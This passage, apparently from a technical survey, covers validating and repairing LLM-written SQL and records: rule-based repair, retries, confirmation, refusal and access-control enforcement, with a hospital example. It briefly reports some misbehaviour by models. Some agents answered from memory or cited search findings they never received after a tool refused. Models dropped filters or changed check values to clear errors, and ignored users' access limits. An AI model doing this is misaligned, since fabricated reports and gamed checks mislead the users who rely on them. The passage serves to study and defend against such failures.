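Two rules can undo each other. One might replace drug names with codes because the database stores codes, while the other replaces codes with names because a report displays names. A developer can find such conflicts by running the full set of rules twice on past outputs and looking for any that change the second time. In live use, the system should limit the number of passes and treat an output that is still changing as a failure.

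### MapleDoctor's rules

The most detailed test of such rules comes from Shen and colleagues, who built a repair program called MapleDoctor from their study of text-to-SQL errors and published it in July 2026. It first repairs the errors that stop a query from running. If the query still doesn't run, MapleDoctor gives up and returns the original. Otherwise it looks for errors that don't cause a failure. It prefers fixed rules and calls a model when they don't give a clear answer:

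| Error | How MapleDoctor finds it | Correction by rule | When it calls a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced column | The database reports an unknown column, but another table has it | Use the table that has the column | Several tables have it |
| Near-miss column name | The database reports an unknown column, and no table has it | Use the column with the most similar spelling | No similar name turns up |
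| Integer division | The syntax tree shows a division of two integers | Convert one of them to a decimal number | Never |
| `=` used for `IN` | The inner query returns several rows | Replace `=` with `IN` | Never |

The rule for misplaced columns works like the hospital example. The rule for near misses needs the same protection against ties as the rule for matching drug names. For example, if a table has the columns `given_on` and `given_by` and a model writes `given_at`, that name differs from both by two letters.

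SQLite drops the fraction when it divides two integers. If 30 of the 120 patients on a ward received prednisolone, a query that divides 30 by 120 returns 0 instead of 0.25. A rule can fix this by converting one number to a decimal before dividing. The rule would be wrong only if the user wanted a whole number, such as the number of full boxes of 30 tablets in a stock of 100.

The rule for `=` and `IN` is riskier. Suppose the model writes this condition:

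```sql
WHERE ward_code = (SELECT ward_code FROM wards
                   WHERE ward_name LIKE 'Card%')
```

The inner query returns both W12 and W14. Many databases would report an error, but SQLite silently uses the first row. If that row is W12, the query counts only Cardiology patients. MapleDoctor would replace `=` with `IN`, and the query would then count the patients of both wards. If the user meant Cardiology, this change would replace an answer that was right by luck with a wrong one. The detector correctly found that the inner query returns two rows, but making the inner query more specific would have been a better correction.

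The test results also suggest that this rule needs care. Across the main tests, it flagged 44 real errors and raised 18 false alarms. Many such false alarms are probably harmless, because an inner query can return the same code several times, and then `=` and `IN` give the same result.

MapleDoctor has other rules that work without a model in simple cases. For example, it replaces functions that the database lacks, such as `YEAR(x)` in SQLite, with an equivalent. If the query uses a column from a table that it doesn't join, MapleDoctor adds the table when there is only one way to link it.

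It always calls a model when it finds a value that a column doesn't allow, a calculation on an unsuitable column, or a suspicious result such as no rows. The prompt describes the error and its location, and includes repair instructions and the relevant part of the database schema.

### What the repair experiments found

Before building MapleDoctor, Shen and colleagues tested five existing repair methods on queries that MAC-SQL, one of the four systems in their study, had generated for BIRD with GPT-3.5. Of these queries, 690 were wrong. All five methods prompt the model for a new query, but they differ in when they do so and what they include in the prompt.

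| Method | Queries rewritten | Extra information for the model | Repaired | Mis-repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Exe | only those that fail, return nothing or return empty values | error message | 75 | 4 |
| LLM-Plain | all | none | 140 | 47 |
| LLM-Exe | all | the query's result | 148 | 49 |
| LLM-Value | all | the result and the allowed values | 161 | 53 |
| LLM-Extr | all | examples of repairs involving maximum and minimum values | 137 | 55 |

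Asking the model to rewrite everything repaired about twice as many queries as Rule-Exe but broke more than ten times as many. True information could also cause the model to break a correct query. One query correctly counted club members living in the state of Maryland. After LLM-Value provided the information that "Maryland" also appeared in the column of city names, the model changed the query to look for a city called Maryland.

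The researchers then compared MapleDoctor with the four systems' own repair steps on ten combinations of system, model and benchmark, with 3,771 wrong queries in total. MapleDoctor repaired 727 queries and mis-repaired 75, while the systems' own steps repaired 424 and mis-repaired 250. DIN-SQL, one of the four systems, asks the model to review every query. On BIRD, this step repaired 61 queries and broke 113, so it made the results worse overall.

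Of MapleDoctor's 75 mis-repairs, 72 involved its model-based repairer. In 17 cases, the model added a type conversion to values that were really text. In nine, it removed a column that the user had asked for. The other three mis-repairs came from the fixed rules for `=` and for misspelt columns.

That is a very good record, since the rules repaired 136 errors in just one of the ten combinations. But it isn't a fair comparison of rules and models, because the rules handled the cases with an obvious correction and the model got the rest.

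The rules also save time. MapleDoctor took 1.2 seconds per query on average, including 1.1 seconds for calls to the model. The methods that rewrite every query took 3.5 to 8.0 seconds.

#### Empty results

MapleDoctor treats an empty result as a sign of an error. This detector flagged 232 errors on BIRD with no false alarms, but on Spider it flagged 51 errors and raised 88 false alarms. The difference suggests that BIRD's questions almost always have an answer, while some of Spider's don't.

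A hospital database is more like Spider in this respect. An empty result is a good reason to recheck the query but not to change it, because zero is the right answer if nobody on the ward received a drug. A repair program that keeps revising the query until it returns a non-zero count may get one by dropping a condition.

#### Newer models

The main tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues also tested MapleDoctor on new sets of questions and with four open-weight models, of which Qwen3-14B is the most recent. The table shows its results for MapleDoctor and two of the simpler methods, with repairs before the slash and mis-repairs after it:

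| Benchmark | Questions | Rule-Exe | LLM-Exe | MapleDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 1,179 | 29 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 53 / 25 |
| Spider | 1,032 | 13 / 1 | 81 / 33 | 65 / 5 |
| ScienceBenchmark | 599 | 22 / 1 | 38 / 14 | 19 / 11 |

MapleDoctor did best on Spider, but LLM-Exe did slightly better on BIRD. On ScienceBenchmark, which contains questions about scientific databases, even Rule-Exe repaired more queries than MapleDoctor and broke far fewer. MapleDoctor's advantage was clearer with some of the other models. With Mistral-Nemo on Spider, for instance, it repaired 59 queries and broke 15, while LLM-Plain repaired 81 and broke 141.

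The paper's claim that fewer than 0.2% of queries were mis-repaired in these tests is true only of the best run, which had two mis-repairs in 1,032 questions. With Qwen3 on BIRD, the rate was about 2%. All these models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how many errors MapleDoctor would find in the leading models' queries.

### When repair does more harm than good

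The *net benefit* of a repair method is the number of repairs minus the number of mis-repairs. It depends on the method and also on how often the generating model is right:

```text
net benefit = wrong outputs × share repaired
            - right outputs × share broken
```

As the model improves, there are fewer wrong outputs to repair and more right ones to break. If the two shares stay the same, the net benefit reaches zero when the model's accuracy is

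```text
break-even accuracy = share repaired / (share repaired + share broken)
```

The MAC-SQL queries for BIRD give an idea of the numbers. Besides the 690 wrong queries, there were about 654 right ones.

| Method | Wrong queries repaired | Right queries broken | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Value | 23.3% | 8.1% | 74% |
| MapleDoctor | 19.0% | 1.2% | 94% |
| Rule-Exe | 10.9% | 0.6% | 95% |

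LLM-Value had the highest net benefit of the five simple methods, but as models become more accurate, it would be the first of these three to break more queries than it repairs. With a model that gets 90% of queries right, it would repair about 23 of every 1,000 queries and break about 73.

The real break-even points are probably lower, because a better model's remaining errors tend to be harder to repair. When MAC-SQL was run with GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 on BIRD, MapleDoctor repaired 13% of the wrong queries, down from 19%, and its mis-repairs rose from 8 to 13. Its net benefit fell from 123 queries to 52. For DEA-SQL, another of the four systems, the net benefit fell from 30 queries to 5 on Spider.

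Hong and colleagues found cases where the net benefit did turn negative. They applied the same repair methods to queries that GPT-4o wrote directly and to queries from OpenSearch-SQL, a more accurate text-to-SQL system. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on BIRD:

| Repair method | GPT-4o | OpenSearch-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 71.4 |
| DIN-SQL's self-correction | 58.2 | 61.3 |
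| SQLFixAgent | 58.7 | 68.8 |
| SHARE | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| ErrorLLM | 66.2 | 72.3 |

The three older methods all raised GPT-4o's score and lowered OpenSearch-SQL's. ErrorLLM, the researchers' own system, raised both, though OpenSearch-SQL gained less than one point. ErrorLLM uses a model trained to recognise 12 kinds of error and leaves a query unchanged if it finds none. The researchers observed that a model told to fix an error usually changes even a correct query, so avoiding false alarms is very important.

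Models make all of these repairs. ErrorLLM also uses a set of fixed rules to detect errors, and these have the opposite weakness. Every query the rules flagged was wrong, but they found only 6.5% of the wrong queries. Removing the rules lowered the system's accuracy by only 0.26 points. So as models improve, a good set of fixed rules is more likely to become unnecessary than harmful.

A developer can estimate a rule's net benefit before using it. *DexterSQL* (Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives correction rules from a model's past mistakes. Each rule has a summary, a bad pattern, a correct pattern and an instruction for converting one to the other. One rule covers the same integer-division error as MapleDoctor's rule. A model decides where each rule applies and makes the change, so these aren't strictly rule-based corrections, but the test the rules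 must pass would also suit fixed rules.

The system tries each new rule on a mixture of right and wrong queries with known answers. It keeps a rule only if the rule repairs at least one query and makes less than a fifth as many mis-repairs as repairs. A rule that fails goes back to the model for revision, up to three times.

The result of this test depends on the proportion of right and wrong queries in the batch. Suppose a rule repairs ten queries and breaks one in a batch with equal numbers of right and wrong queries. The rule passes easily, with 0.1 queries broken for each one repaired. If the model in live use is right 95% of the time, however, there are 19 right queries for every wrong one, and the ratio rises to 1.9. A developer should therefore test rules on a realistic sample of the current model's outputs, and retest them whenever the model changes.

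### Reject or correct?

One argument for rejecting every faulty output, rather than correcting any, is that silent corrections can hide a larger fault. Shen and colleagues found an example in CHESS, one of the systems they studied. On BIRD with GPT-3.5, CHESS joined tables on unrelated columns 58 times, compared with 27 times for DIN-SQL and 6 for MAC-SQL. A bug in CHESS's code left the columns that link the tables out of the prompt, so the model guessed how to join them. The developers of CHESS confirmed the bug and fixed it.

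If a guard had silently replaced the wrong columns, many of these queries would have worked, and the bug might have gone unnoticed. The bug would still have caused errors in the queries the guard couldn't repair.

A guard that logs every correction can give users their answers without hiding errors from developers. Developers can see how often each rule makes a change, and a sudden rise in corrected joins points to a bug as clearly as a rise in failed queries would. If the guard also corrects an output only when there is exactly one valid correction, the log will contain few guesses, and anyone can check an entry against the registry.

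This reply is convincing for something like a misplaced column, but it depends on somebody reading the log. An automatic alert when a rule's weekly count jumps is more reliable than checking the log occasionally. Users should also see any correction that affects which records the query covers, because they, unlike the developer, know what they meant.

Rejecting the output is still better than repairing it when a mistake would be hard to undo. If the guard incorrectly repairs a query that counts patients, someone can run a better query later, but an incorrectly repaired delete command may permanently remove records, even though the log will show the error.

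## Retrying, asking the user or refusing

Some failed checks have no single correction that a rule could safely make, so the system needs more information. The model may find it by rereading the request, or the user may have to supply it. If neither can, the system should refuse.

### What to tell the model

A *retry* sends the model an error message and asks for a new output. Many libraries have this built in. *Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a setting in a Java library that adds the validation error to the prompt and calls the model again, with up to three attempts by default.

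The message matters. If the model writes `"ward": "W13"` and the guard replies "invalid record", the model has to guess which field is wrong. A better message names the field, the broken rule, the allowed values and the parts to leave alone:

```json
{
  "field": "ward",
  "value": "W13",
  "problem": "no ward in the registry has this code",
  "candidates": [
    { "code": "W12", "name": "Cardiology" },
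    { "code": "W14", "name": "Cardiac Surgery" }
  ],
  "keep": ["measure", "drug", "from"]
}
```

The candidates should include only items that this user may see, since the model could repeat them in its reply.

Such messages work well for simple errors of form. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) had three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write treatment records for 320 clinical scenarios. Each record included a diagnosis code, a procedure code, a dosing frequency and a dose unit. When a record failed validation, the model received a list of the faulty fields and the rules they broke, and could retry up to three times.

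| | Records that fit the schema, out of 960 |
|---|---|
| First output | 854 (89.0%) |
| After one retry | 931 (97.0%) |
| After two retries | 950 (99.0%) |
| After three retries | 950 (99.0%) |

Most failures were differences in notation, such as "BD" where the schema required "BID" (both mean twice a day), or "CPT_74140" instead of "74140". An alias table could have fixed these without another call to the model. Shen also reports that no record got worse, but the loop ran only on invalid records, so it could not have broken a valid one.

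The validator checks only the format of the codes. If a model replaced a badly formatted diagnosis code with a well-formed one that doesn't exist, the replacement would count as a successful repair in the study. Nobody assessed whether the records made clinical sense.

Two of the schema's rules show how a retry can lead a model to give a false answer. The fields for whether someone has checked the patient's allergies and possible drug interactions accept only `true`. A model that correctly writes `false` gets an error message, and the easiest way to clear the error is to change the value without checking anything. The schema also limits dose units to mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". One of the ten records that never passed used mg/kg/hour, a normal unit for a drip. If the model had changed this to "mg", the record would have passed with the wrong dose.

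This is one reason to limit retries, apart from time and cost. Suppose a request has no correct answer in the schema, and each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a record that passes anyway. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong record gets through is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. Two retries are probably enough for most purposes, and in the clinical study the third retry brought no improvement.

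### The retry that dropped a filter

A retry usually asks the model for the whole output again, so the model can change parts that were right. *Post-SQLFix*, published in October 2026, describes a repair system that guards against this. In its main example, a user asks for the district of the account behind order 33333, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT account.district_id
FROM order
WHERE order_id = 33333;
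```

The query has two faults. It uses `order`, a reserved word in SQL, as a table name without quotation marks, and it uses a column from `account` without joining that table. A database reports the second fault only after the first is fixed. When the researchers passed only the database's error messages to the model, the repair took three rounds because the model kept fixing one error and reintroducing the other.

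The repair system finds both faults without running the query. It adds the quotation marks by rule. It then looks up `district_id`, finds it in `account`, and sees in the database schema that `account_id` links the two tables. It gives the model this join and tells it to keep the filter on the order number. The model returns:

```sql
SELECT account.district_id
FROM "order"
JOIN account ON "order".account_id = account.account_id;
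```

The join is right, but the `WHERE` clause is gone, so the query returns a district for every order in the table. It runs without an error, so an ordinary retry loop would accept it.

The system's *monitor*, a piece of fixed code, compares the new query with the old one. The monitor had allowed only an added join, so it rejects the new query for removing the filter. The model tries again from the original query, with a message explaining why the last repair failed. This time its query has both the join and the filter, and the monitor accepts it.

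Because only one join was possible, fixed code could have added it without a model and without putting the filter at risk. A model is more useful when several joins are possible or the query needs restructuring.

Models damage queries in this way because deleting the part that causes an error is often the easiest way to make the error go away. In another of the paper's examples, the task was to find the average number of schools that opened per month in Alameda County in 1980. The query contained `AVG(COUNT(...))`, which SQL does not allow. Given only the database's error message, Qwen2.5-Coder removed the `AVG`, and the query then returned a list of monthly counts instead of their average.

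### When to accept a repair

The monitor accepts a new query only if it meets three conditions:

1. It has fewer violations than the current query.
2. It doesn't bring back any violation that an earlier accepted repair removed.
3. Every change is one that a proposed repair permits, and everything else stays the same.

The second condition matters because a repair that fixed two faults and brought back an old one would still pass on the count alone. For the third condition, each type of repair has a list of the parts it may change. For example, a repair that adds a join may change the tables and join conditions, but not the selected columns, filters or grouping.

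The first condition also limits how long the process can run. The number of violations is a whole number that falls by at least one with every accepted repair and can't go below zero. Therefore:

```text
accepted repairs <= violations at the start
model calls      <= violations at the start × attempts per repair
```

The system allows five attempts per repair, so a query with three violations can go through at most three accepted repairs and 15 model calls. If all five attempts at a repair fail, the system returns the last accepted query, which still contains violations. The loop is guaranteed to stop but not to fix every violation, so the guard still has to check the query before running it.

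The rule can reject useful progress. In one case, the model restructured a query correctly but used the function `YEAR()`, which SQLite lacks. The number of violations rose from one to two, so the monitor discarded the whole attempt, and the model had to restructure the query again with a function SQLite supports.

The third condition also prevents a repair from correcting other mistakes. Suppose a hospital query is missing a join and filters on prednisone instead of prednisolone. A model that detected the wrong drug while adding the join couldn't correct it, because the repair isn't allowed to change filters.

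A hospital record needs a much simpler method. If only the ward failed its check, the guard can take the new ward from the model's second answer and copy every other field from the first. *LocalIntent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places a similar limit on changes in a system for controlling smart buildings, though the system's single retry added little to the overall results.

### What the retries achieved

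The researchers tested their system on BIRD, Spider and a 500-question subset of BIRD that they ran on SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL. Two existing text-to-SQL systems, Gen-SQL and TA-SQL, wrote the queries. The table shows the results on BIRD's 1,534 questions with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Repair method | Gen-SQL: correct | Gen-SQL: fail to run | TA-SQL: correct | TA-SQL: fail to run |
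|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 340 | 45.9% | 306 |
| Retry with database errors | 49.9% | 84 | 51.3% | 72 |
| Post-SQLFix | 53.3% | 44 | 52.9% | 16 |

The gain over retries that used only database errors was 3.4 percentage points for one system and 1.6 for the other. Across six models used to repair TA-SQL's queries, the gain ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 points. The paper's headline gain of 11.6 points was instead measured against Gen-SQL without the added checks and repairs, and in that comparison the checker also corrected table and column names before the model wrote the SQL.

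The table also implies that repair turned many errors into wrong answers, which the paper doesn't discuss. With TA-SQL, the system made 290 failing queries run, but the number of correct answers rose by only about 107, so roughly 180 queries that used to fail with an error now returned a wrong answer instead. Both outcomes count as wrong on a benchmark, but a hospital is better off with the error, because nobody will act on it. This is another reason to show users what a repair changed.

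Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which repairs are possible. Without that step, 52 of TA-SQL's queries still failed instead of 16, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Without the monitor, 25 failed and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The monitor's value was clearer in a separate test where a model rewrote queries that had returned no rows. Unchecked, the model introduced 21 new violations. When the system rejected rewrites that added violations, there were none, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 46.4% instead of 46.0%.

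Of the 16 queries that still failed, six to eight needed SQL features that the checker doesn't cover. (It leaves out window functions, for instance, which calculate a value from neighbouring rows.) Three or four contained errors for which nobody had written a rule. In the remaining four to six, the model repeatedly failed to follow its instructions and the monitor rejected the results. With the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model, only seven queries still failed. Leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer of these errors.

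### Retrying with a short list

When a field has thousands of allowed values, the error message can't list them all, but it can list near matches. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, where models had to give the dictionary form of words in Old English texts, such as *cuman* ("come") for *com*. A program looked up each answer among the dictionary's entries for the right part of speech. If it found no match, it searched for similar spellings and asked the model to choose again from up to 30 of them.

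The program checked 36,998 answers in 13 runs and intervened 3,418 times. Some answers needed only a standard change of spelling, which it made by itself:

| Intervention | Number | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling change by fixed code | 563 | 560 | 1 |
| Retry, usually with a list | 2,855 | 2,155 | 219 |

The retries spoiled about one right answer for every ten wrong ones they corrected, while the fixed changes spoiled almost none. Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast in MapleDoctor, whose fixed rules caused only three of its 75 mis-repairs.

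The program sends an answer back only when the dictionary has no matching entry, so the 219 spoiled answers were presumably correct forms that the dictionary lacked or listed under another part of speech. When the program rejected them, the model replaced them with wrong ones. A registry with a missing ward would cause the same error. The list should therefore include "none of these", and the guard should respond to that choice by asking the user, refusing, or having someone check the registry.

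### Asking the user

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that asks the user before every answer. It ran for about two years at Apple, where sales staff who couldn't read SQL used it to look up sales and stock figures. A language model helped word the system's questions and replies but did not help write the query. Fixed code matched each request to one of a few thousand question templates, and each template determined the table and the calculation.

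Before running anything, the system showed the user the completed template, for example "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?", and asked if that was correct. The hospital's version might be:

> Number of patients given prednisolone (D202) in Cardiology (W12) since 1 March 2026. Is this what you want?

Fixed code has to write this sentence from the record. If the system repeated the user's words, "the cardiac ward", the user would agree even if the record contained W14. Wu makes a similar point about financial reports, where the same question can have different answers under different accounting rules. A confirmation that doesn't mention the rules gives the user false confidence.

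When the system couldn't complete a template, it asked the user for more information. If a user typed only "sales", it asked for details such as the product or the city. If a request contradicted itself, the system identified the conflict. One user asked for sales in premium-tier and standard stores together. Because a store could belong to both groups, adding the two figures would have counted some sales twice, so the system asked the user to choose one group at a time. If its questions didn't help, it listed the most similar questions that it could answer.

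Confirmation takes every user a little time, even those whose request was clear. As Wu admits, people may also agree without reading carefully, and they seem more likely to do so if the system asks every time. A reasonable compromise for simple counts is to run the query and show the restated question above the result. The system can then ask for confirmation only when an interpretation is doubtful or an action is hard to undo.

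### Refusing

Telling a model to refuse bad requests is not a reliable safeguard. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten small models that turn operators' requests for computing services into performance targets. With plain instructions to reject invalid requests, the models rejected between 0% and 80% of them. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped all ten, and the four strongest then rejected nearly all invalid requests. But requests to place a service in two incompatible locations still got through, because a model could list both locations.

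Some systems estimate how trustworthy the model's answer is and refuse if the estimate is too low. *LatentRefusal* (2026), for example, trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise questions that a database can't answer. The classifier's F1 score was 87–89% on two of the four benchmarks, so it still made a fair number of mistakes.

Wu calls this *statistical abstention* and contrasts it with *structural abstention*, in which the system refuses because the request fits none of its templates. Structural abstention needs no estimate, and the same request always gets the same result. But it works only if the whole request is checked against the template. The hospital record has no field for age, so the model may drop the limit from a request for patients over 70, and the guard then would not refuse the request. A confirmation would also omit the age limit, so the user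 would have to notice that it was missing.

A refusal is more useful if it gives a machine-readable reason. *LLM4OSC* (Fan, 2026) describes a system that turns spoken-style requests into control messages for audio equipment. It refuses if no command matches, two match equally well, a required value is missing, or a value is out of range, and each reason has its own code. Without these rules, when asked to "boost the bass band by 3db" on a device with no bass control, it sent a different command. The final version sent no wrong commands in a 20-item test, but Fan had improved it after earlier versions failed the same test.

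For the hospital, a refusal could look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "refused",
  "reason": "unsupported_condition",
  "text": "over 70",
  "can_answer": "the same count for patients of all ages"
}
```

Fixed code should turn a refusal into the message that the user sees, because a model writing that message may ignore the refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) examined how AI agents respond when a search tool refuses to answer. Two of the agents usually gave up, as they should, and did so more often when the tool explained its refusal (83.7%) than when it didn't (79.5%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tended to answer from memory. Another agent, Search-R1, almost never gave up. It kept searching, and in 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning mentioned a finding that it had never received.

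Refusals also leave some questions unanswered. Wu's system could answer only questions that somebody had written a template for, which suited sales staff with recurring questions but would frustrate an analyst exploring new ones. The team never counted how often the system answered, asked for details or suggested other questions, so the number of unanswered requests is unknown. Wu regrets this and recommends counting all three from the first day.

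The team eventually moved to a design in which a model writes the query using lookup tools. Wu considers this consistent with the original principle because the database still does the arithmetic. But according to Wu's own comparison, when the new design fails, it gives fluent wrong answers, which the templates were meant to prevent. The team evidently accepted this risk because the new design covers more questions.

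Liu and colleagues propose that the system ask the user a question if some reply would turn the request into one it can carry out, and refuse otherwise. Under this rule, it would ask about "the cardiac ward" but refuse a request for "patients over 70".

### The cardiac ward

The guard can detect that "the cardiac ward" is ambiguous only if it receives those words. If the model writes W14, a valid code, in the ward field, every check passes and the user isn't asked which ward they meant. So the model should copy the user's wording into the record and leave the choice of code to the guard, which will find that both Cardiology and Cardiac Surgery match.

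*Retrying* would clear the error without establishing which candidate is correct. Given the two candidates, the model would choose one and return a valid record, but it would have no new information about how the hospital's staff use the phrase. A retry helps only if the conversation contains a clue that the model missed, for instance if the user had just asked about bypass operations.

*Asking* is the best response when the user is present. The system can offer Cardiology, Cardiac Surgery or both. If the user chooses both, the query must count each patient once across the two wards, because adding separate totals would double-count anyone who stayed on both. The system can also record users' choices to check whether staff use the phrase consistently enough to make it an alias for one ward.

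*Refusing* makes sense when nobody is there to reply, as in a report that runs automatically every Monday. The report should leave the number blank and list the two possible wards. For a harmless count, the system could also run both queries and label the results, if the user is allowed to see data from both wards. This avoids a delay, but three ambiguous phrases with two readings each would produce eight results. Running both versions also doesn't work for a request to message every patient on the ward, because patients on the wrong ward would receive the message too.

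## Enforcing business definitions and access limits

A query can use real tables and canonical codes and run without an error, yet break the organisation's own rules. It may count the wrong thing, leave out a condition that every report should include, or show a ward manager another ward's patients. A guard that checks names one at a time will miss these errors, so it also needs rules about the whole query.

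According to *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), such rules usually cover formulas, joins, which table to use for each kind of question, how the data represent special cases, and what vague words mean by default. For example, a rule may specify whether "sales" means online sales or all sales.

### Counting doses instead of patients

Suppose that the hospital's `administrations` table also has a `status` column, because nurses record the doses that patients refuse as well as those they take. The registry entry for counting patients could look like this:

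```yaml
patient_count:
  table: administrations        # one row per dose
  formula: COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
  required_filter: status = 'given'
  permitted_joins:
    - administrations.drug_code = drugs.drug_code
    - administrations.ward_code = wards.ward_code
```

Suppose also that Cardiology has given prednisolone to three patients since March:

| patient_id | given_on | status |
|---|---|---|
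| 417 | 3 March | given |
| 417 | 4 March | given |
| 417 | 5 March | given |
| 502 | 9 April | given |
| 618 | 2 May | given |
| 618 | 3 May | given |

A query that counts patients with `COUNT(*)` returns 6, the number of doses, instead of 3, the number of patients. The guard can catch this only if the model names the intended measure (`patient_count`) next to the SQL. The guard looks up the entry for that measure, which requires `COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)`, then parses the query and finds `COUNT(*)` on a table with one row per dose. It rejects the query and gives the model the approved formula.

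The same entry catches two other mistakes. If the query leaves out `status = 'given'`, it may count patients who refused every dose. And if a `patients` table records the ward where each patient is now, a join on that column would credit Cardiology with doses that another ward gave. The database would run this join because the column exists, but the entry catches it because it isn't on the list.

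A check that requires the exact formula will also reject some correct queries. For example, the model could select the distinct patients in an inner query and count the rows, which also gives 3. Rejecting such a query causes a retry but does no other harm.

`DISTINCT` fixes counts but not sums. Suppose patient 417 received three 40 mg doses, 120 mg in total, and the query joins a table of diagnoses in which this patient has two rows. The join pairs every dose with every diagnosis, so the sum becomes 240 mg. Summing only the distinct values gives 40 mg, which is also wrong. The query has to add up the doses before it joins any other table.

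Ai's insurance system writes its SQL this way, using fixed code to calculate each measure in its own subquery and then join the results. The code determines when this is necessary from registry notes on whether each join can multiply rows. People write these notes from their knowledge of the business rather than from the current data, which may contain no patient with two diagnoses even if such patients are possible.

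For the same reason, a small test database can hide the error. In one of Ai's tests, a careless join gave the right answer, 2, on the original data, but gave 3 once the data contained an extra relationship that should not have affected the result. A developer who tests counting rules needs to add such rows.

Access rules can also depend on how a query uses a column. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that assigns each column one of four settings: a query may display it, use it only in conditions, use it only inside a calculation such as an average, or not use it at all. Under the third setting, a user could see the average salary but not individual salaries. This setting also needs a minimum group size, because an average over one person would reveal that person's salary.

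### The seven checks in GROUND

*GROUND* (July 2026) applies such rules to model-written SQL. Its main test database imitates a car dealer group's reporting system, with 11 tables, ten approved measures, and four users with access to different dealers' data.

| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tables and columns | Each one must exist | A query uses an invented table of dealer profits |
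| Formula | The query must contain the approved formula | A query makes up a formula for "customer lifetime value" |
| Joins | Each join must be on the approved list | A query links vehicles directly to lines of repair orders |
| Counting unit | Counts and averages of orders must use distinct order numbers | A query counts the lines of each order |
| Filters | All conditions attached to the measure must be present | Service revenue includes warranty work |
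| Access | The user's restriction must be present and no wider than allowed | A regional manager sees dealers nationwide |
| Cost | Questions about a period need a date filter, and no query may fetch every column of a large table | A query reads every year to report on one month |

When a check fails, the model receives the list of violations and can revise the query up to three times or decline to answer.

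Many systems give the model business rules but don't check that its output follows them. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from JPMorganChase that puts the user's business rules in the prompt. Its automatic checks test whether the SQL parses, whether it runs, and whether the number of rows looks reasonable. If the model omits a required filter, these checks will usually let the query through.

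#### The main test

Four systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8, answered the same 100 questions. Eighty-two called for SQL, and the other 18 called for a refusal or a question to the user. The systems differed in what the model received, and only GROUND checked the result.

| System | What the model received | Correct answers | Missing filters | Access violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Table definitions | 0% | 78% | 78% |
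| Retrieval | Descriptions of tables and columns that matched the question | 0% | 53% | 53% |
| Definitions only | Approved measures and groupings | 50.0% | 0% | 35% |
| GROUND | All definitions, the permitted joins and the user's access rule | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |

The first two access figures probably overstate how often users would have seen forbidden data, because GROUND's access check also fails any query that isn't limited to active dealers, even if the user is allowed to see every dealer. That condition is also one of the required filters, which would explain why the two columns match for these systems.

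The 35% is more informative because, with the approved definitions, the model left out no required filters and made no counting errors but still ignored the user's restriction in about a third of cases. GROUND concludes that definitions improve the figures, but only enforcement keeps users within their access limits.

GROUND used about five times as many tokens per question as the direct system, mostly because the definitions made the prompt longer. It took 7.8 seconds on average instead of 6.1.

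#### Vehicle-safety data

The dealer data were synthetic, and a program had generated most of the correct answers from the same definitions that GROUND used. The second test avoided both problems by using real data and handwritten correct queries for its 40 questions. The data included 271,718 consumer complaints from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, along with recalls and safety ratings. Each manufacturer's analysts could see only complaints about their own company's vehicles.

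GROUND correctly answered every question that required SQL and had no access violations. The other systems got 62–68% right and broke the access rule on 25–33% of questions. The violation rate was 33% for both the direct system and the one with definitions, so including the definitions did not reduce violations.

The queries also put less load on the database. Every GROUND query had a filter that let the database use an index, while the systems without definitions read an average of 7,000 to 32,000 rows per query in full-table scans.

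#### Harder questions and other models

The third test used 40 questions designed to make GROUND fail. Sixteen asked for a plausible but undefined measure, such as an "injury rate" or a "complaint severity index", that was not on the list of measures to refuse. The test covered four models. In the table, the figure before each slash is the average for the direct and retrieval systems, and the figure after it is GROUND's average over three runs.

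| Model | Access violations | Invented or wrong formulas | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% / 0% | 55% / 7.5% | 50% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% / 0% | 59% / 4% | 71% / 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.5% / 0% | 48% / 1% | 61% / 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% / 0% | 70% / 4% | 32% / 25% |

GROUND had no access violations and no missing filters with any model in any run. But it didn't make the weaker models more accurate. Only 63% of Llama's queries ran under GROUND, compared with 95% without it, perhaps because the model handled the long prompt poorly.

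Most of the remaining failures came from questions where the model had to detect that a measure was undefined. When asked for the "year-over-year change" in complaints, Opus 4.8 wrote its own growth formula in all three runs instead of declining. The formula check probably missed this because the invented formula contained an approved one, the count of complaints. A stricter check could require every column in the result to be an approved measure or grouping, which would reject the growth formula and any other calculation that nobody had approved in advance.

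### Did enforcement make the difference?

GROUND's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion about enforcement. Only GROUND's model received the user's access rule. The other models received the user's identity but not which dealers that user could see, so any restriction they applied was a guess. The fall from 35% to 0% could therefore come from telling the model the rule, from checking the query, or from both.

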